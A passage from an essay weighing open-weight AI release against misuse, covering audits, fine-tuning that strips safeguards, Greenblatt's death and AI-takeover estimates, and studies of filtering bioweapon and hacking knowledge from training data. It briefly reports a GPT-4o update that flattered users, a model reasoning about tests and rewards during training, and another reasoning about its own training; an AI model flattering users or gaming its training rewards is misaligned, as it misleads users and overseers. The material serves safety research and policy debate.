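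NTIA quotes a comment from IBM arguing that safety evaluations are severely limited without "deep access", including access to the weights. This supports Biderman's view of what an auditor needs, but it does not show that everyone else needs the same access, since an auditor could examine the weights on the developer's own computers.

Compulsory audits like those NTIA proposed would meet her objection to audits that need a company's approval, because companies could no longer refuse them. When NTIA wrote, the government's AI Safety Institute was already planning to test leading models before and after release. Audits would do less to address her complaint about results that nobody can reproduce. NTIA warned that forced disclosures could expose companies' proprietary information. Some of the evidence would therefore probably stay confidential, and the public would have to trust the auditor's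 conclusion.

Mediated access also costs money to run, which could make concentration worse. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that academic labs build most AI tools for biological design and usually share them openly. Many of these labs lack the time, funding and infrastructure to maintain an interface for outside users. Large companies can easily afford one, so a rule replacing public release with mediated access would burden small developers most.

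Yet some questions call for mediated access even when the weights are public. Weights, checkpoints and training data don't show how closely a developer monitors its models in use, or how it responds when its own staff raise a warning. Both depend on people and software inside the company, so someone has to investigate there.

Developers also find problems themselves and sometimes report them. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had reasoned elaborately about tests and rewards during training. A reader of Biderman's account of hidden dangers would not expect such a disclosure, and OpenAI was better placed than any outsider to notice the reasoning.

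But outside researchers could not repeat the observation because they had neither the checkpoints nor the training records. One report shows that companies sometimes publish bad news, but outsiders cannot know how many similar findings companies have kept to themselves.

None of this measures whether concentration slows safety research overall, and Biderman offers no measure either. The Georgetown survey gives her claim some indirect support, because researchers working on closed models did almost nothing except prompt them.

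But that pattern may also have arisen because researchers who wanted to look inside a model picked an open-weight one. If so, concentration would have changed which models they studied more than how much they got done, and the harm to safety would depend on how much the best closed models differ from the open-weight ones.

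## The misuse objection, her replies and her concessions

Anyone who can download a model's weights to study it can also use them to do harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues set out this objection in detail in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), although they also value open models. The 22 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

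### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers, check who its customers are, ban those it catches misusing the model, and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Removing such a model from download sites makes it harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies.

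Safeguards that come with the weights are also unreliable. Filters on requests and answers are separate programs that a user can choose not to run. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, changes the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it, sometimes by accident. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal laborious. Casper (2025) said in a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that a quick search of the model-sharing site Hugging Face turned up about 7,000 models fine-tuned specifically to have no safeguards.

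Some of the harm is already happening. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, says offenders prefer these models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where nobody can moderate them. This shows that people will use an open model for serious crime when it suits their purpose, though it is not an argument against releasing a language model like Pythia, since the models involved are image generators.

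The greater worry about language models is what they will soon be able to do. In 2025 several leading companies said that their newest closed models might be close to giving beginners serious help with biological weapons, and open-weight models were not far behind. EleutherAI's reassurance in 2021 covered only models of about GPT-3's size.

In the talk, subtitled "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable", Casper accepted both this objection and Biderman's claim about research. Casper said that open-weight models spread power, make a great deal of safety research possible, and may be necessary for any good future with AI. Casper's response to the danger is to develop better safeguards for open models. This makes most sense if the release of powerful models is inevitable, because making them safer is then more useful than arguing about whether to release them. Governments could still restrict release,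 but a ban in one country would not bind developers in another.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify both sides of the argument. He wrote the essay shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Greenblatt considers what would happen if models with that ability had open weights.

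Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had it. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts COVID-19's death toll at around 30 million and guesses that open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase about three times as large or some allowance for worse pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

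At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that open weights bring ordinary economic benefits on that scale. If these were the only considerations, releasing such models would therefore do more harm than good.

But Greenblatt also sees a roughly 30% chance that AI systems will take over from humans, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, averaged across possible outcomes. Open weights could reduce that danger because researchers outside the companies could fine-tune models freely, study versions that never refuse, and examine their internals. They would also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, but would not campaign for release, because the deaths would be a serious harm and the gain is uncertain. Greenblatt thinks people who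 worry mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against release either.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 20%. In a world of about eight billion people, 20% means 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open releases would break even if it reduced the danger by one part in 16,000. If the danger were a thousand times smaller, the releases would have to reduce it by one part in 16, which would be a lot for outside research to achieve. Greenblatt acknowledges that release could also increase the danger by helping outsiders build more powerful models.

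This defence of open weights differs from EleutherAI's early one because it does not assume that secrecy has failed. It is also conditional. Greenblatt would value open weights much less if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, and would probably oppose release once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy themselves and keep running without human help.

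The first of those conditions may no longer be far off. O'Brien (2026), a lead author of EleutherAI's research on safeguards, wrote in the autumn that Anthropic's Claude was automating experiments around the clock and giving "tremendous uplift". This is one researcher's impression of a closed model, not a measurement of algorithmic progress. But by December the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks.

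Another objection came from a reader of Greenblatt's essay, who said that safety researchers had barely used the largest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and worked mostly with models of 8 to 32 billion weights. If so, developers could publish small models, keep the most capable ones closed, and preserve most of the research. The Georgetown survey of model use supports the reader's claim, since its sample consisted mostly of small and mid-sized models. Greenblatt agreed that the value of large open models was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger ones over time. The discovery that GLM-5.3 reasons about its own training is an example of research on a model near the frontier.

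### Leaving the knowledge out

Greenblatt also wanted developers of open-weight models to remove dangerous virology from their training data, and guessed that this might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. That August, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released a study of the idea. Biderman (2025) summed it up on the social network Bluesky by asking those who feared that language models would teach people about bioweapons, "Have you tried just... not teaching LLMs about bioweapons?"

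*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) credits Biderman with the original idea. O'Brien and Casper led the work, and Biderman was one of three senior advisers. Refusal training leaves knowledge in the model and teaches the model not to share it. Data filtering is meant to stop the model from learning that knowledge at all, so an attacker has nothing to uncover.

The researchers used a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge: biology that is relevant to such weapons but safe to publish. Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on this material. They filtered the training text in two stages:

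- A list of about 6,000 terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific papers. If a document contained fewer than two of the terms, it went straight into the training data. More than 90% of documents passed.
- A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, which read the rest and estimated whether each document really contained the unwanted biology.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team then trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion weights and the same design as the Pythia model of that size. Each processed 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a higher-quality selection. One model received unfiltered text. Another, the "strong filter" model, received no document that the word list had flagged. The "weak filter" model differed from the strong filter model only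 in the last phase, when its text included flagged documents that the classifier had classified as harmless.

The strong filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase, many of them harmless, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. EleutherAI mentions a slight drop on a broad knowledge test with the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, its article about the paper. Any loss was small, at least for models this size.

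For comparison, the researchers took the unfiltered model and added circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal computation when it detects a forbidden topic. They also tried a strengthened version. They then tested how well each approach held up when somebody retrained the model or put the missing information in the prompt:

| Test | Circuit breaking | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
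| Multiple-choice questions | Knowledge falls furthest | Knowledge falls, but less |
| Fill-in questions | Knowledge falls | Knowledge falls furthest, to about the level of guessing |
| Retraining on unrelated text | Soon fails | Holds |
| Retraining on the removed subject | Soon fails | Weakens slowly but stays below the unfiltered model |
| Relevant text supplied in the prompt | Mostly holds | Fails |
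| Retraining and relevant text together | Fails | Fails |

The most important result is that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the existing safeguards, up to 300 million tokens on the removed subject. Since the models differed only in their training data, the filtering must have caused the difference. The University of Oxford, whose researchers took part, quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the result, because the filtered models did relearn some of the material.

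O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. Someone who can retrain a model a little can usually afford to retrain it more. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get, since the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. EleutherAI hopes filtering will be enough against attackers who lack such data, but does not expect it to stop those who have plenty.

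This creates a problem for Biderman's demand that developers publish their training data. A developer could safely publish the text it kept after filtering, but publishing the text it removed would give attackers the data they lack. EleutherAI could be open about its own filtering because the biology text it removed was harmless. If the removed text contained real weapons knowledge, outsiders would have to take the developer's word for what was in it, or an auditor would have to check it confidentially.

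Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of danger. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Their models could not follow instructions as a commercial chatbot does, and the team tested only one subject, with written questions. Researchers at Anthropic found much the same as EleutherAI, but Casper and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. They say such results are hard to compare because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed.

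*Deep Ignorance* also leaves open whether much larger models could work out the missing facts on their own, a question Biderman had raised in her Senate statement.

### A harder case: hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot used filtering on a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

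Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so an attacker who switched to the filtered Kimi would still get a much better tool. In EleutherAI's experiment, by contrast, filtering lowered scores on the fill-in questions to about the level of guessing.

The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. Breaking into software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it, so a developer that removed everything useful to attackers would have a model that was bad at programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. But Moonshot's model is also far more capable than EleutherAI's, and the two developers used different filters and tests, so the results do not show how much each factor mattered.

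O'Brien called Moonshot's results "pretty weak" and complained that the headlines had missed this. O'Brien wrote that one could plausibly accuse the company of using filtering to look safer than it was.

Weak filtering matters less if open models help defenders at least as much as attackers. A reader replying to an earlier question from O'Brien argued that models can find and patch a flaw more easily than they can turn one into a working attack, so anyone who seriously tries to protect a system should have the advantage over attackers. But the reader added that most attacks hit systems nobody is seriously trying to protect, and better tools won't help those systems unless somebody uses them. The relative ease of patching also becomes less reassuring as models get better at turning flaws into working attacks, as Kimi's scores suggest they have.

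### What Biderman and her co-authors concede

O'Brien's view of *Deep Ignorance* has changed. The paper played down the risk of users supplying dangerous information in the prompt, on the grounds that a person who could find the text could simply read it. O'Brien now thinks this reasoning held for chatbots but is outdated, because a model that works for hours on its own can do much more with a document than its user could. O'Brien worries that the paper was too optimistic and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. A robust solution would also have to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material it is given, and no known technique does this reliably once an attacker can retrain the model. O'Brien still values open models for outside safety research.

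That reassessment is O'Brien's, but Biderman put her name to a paper that already concedes that open weights create risks of their own, because people can alter the models and use them unobserved. It also concedes that safeguards inside the model may not be enough. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper had mostly played down the danger from individuals.

The study also supports her case for open research. It relied on a public dataset and on other developers' open-weight models, and EleutherAI argues that companies had not published comparable work because they feared competitors and copyright lawsuits. However, the study did not need anyone to release a frontier model. EleutherAI trained its own models, and CoreWeave donated processors for developing the filters.

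Biderman remains sceptical of some claims about AI risk. In July 2025, three weeks before announcing the study, she complained on Bluesky that people had built careers on papers whose frightening headlines would have become harmless with a small change to the experiment. She named no papers, so the complaint is hard to assess, but it fits her view that researchers should publish enough for others to rerun their experiments.

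Biderman also thinks a company's power to watch and restrict the users of its closed models can itself be harmful, though critics of open weights count it as a safety advantage. That September OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and add parental controls to ChatGPT. Biderman wrote that this would restrict liberty and encourage censorship without making children safer online.

The effort put into filtering is also hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's guess in 2021 that a few very dangerous actors would cause nearly all the harm. If that were true, filtering would prevent very little, because it mainly stops people without expertise or good data. It is worth the effort only if amateurs could do serious damage, as Greenblatt assumes in his estimate.
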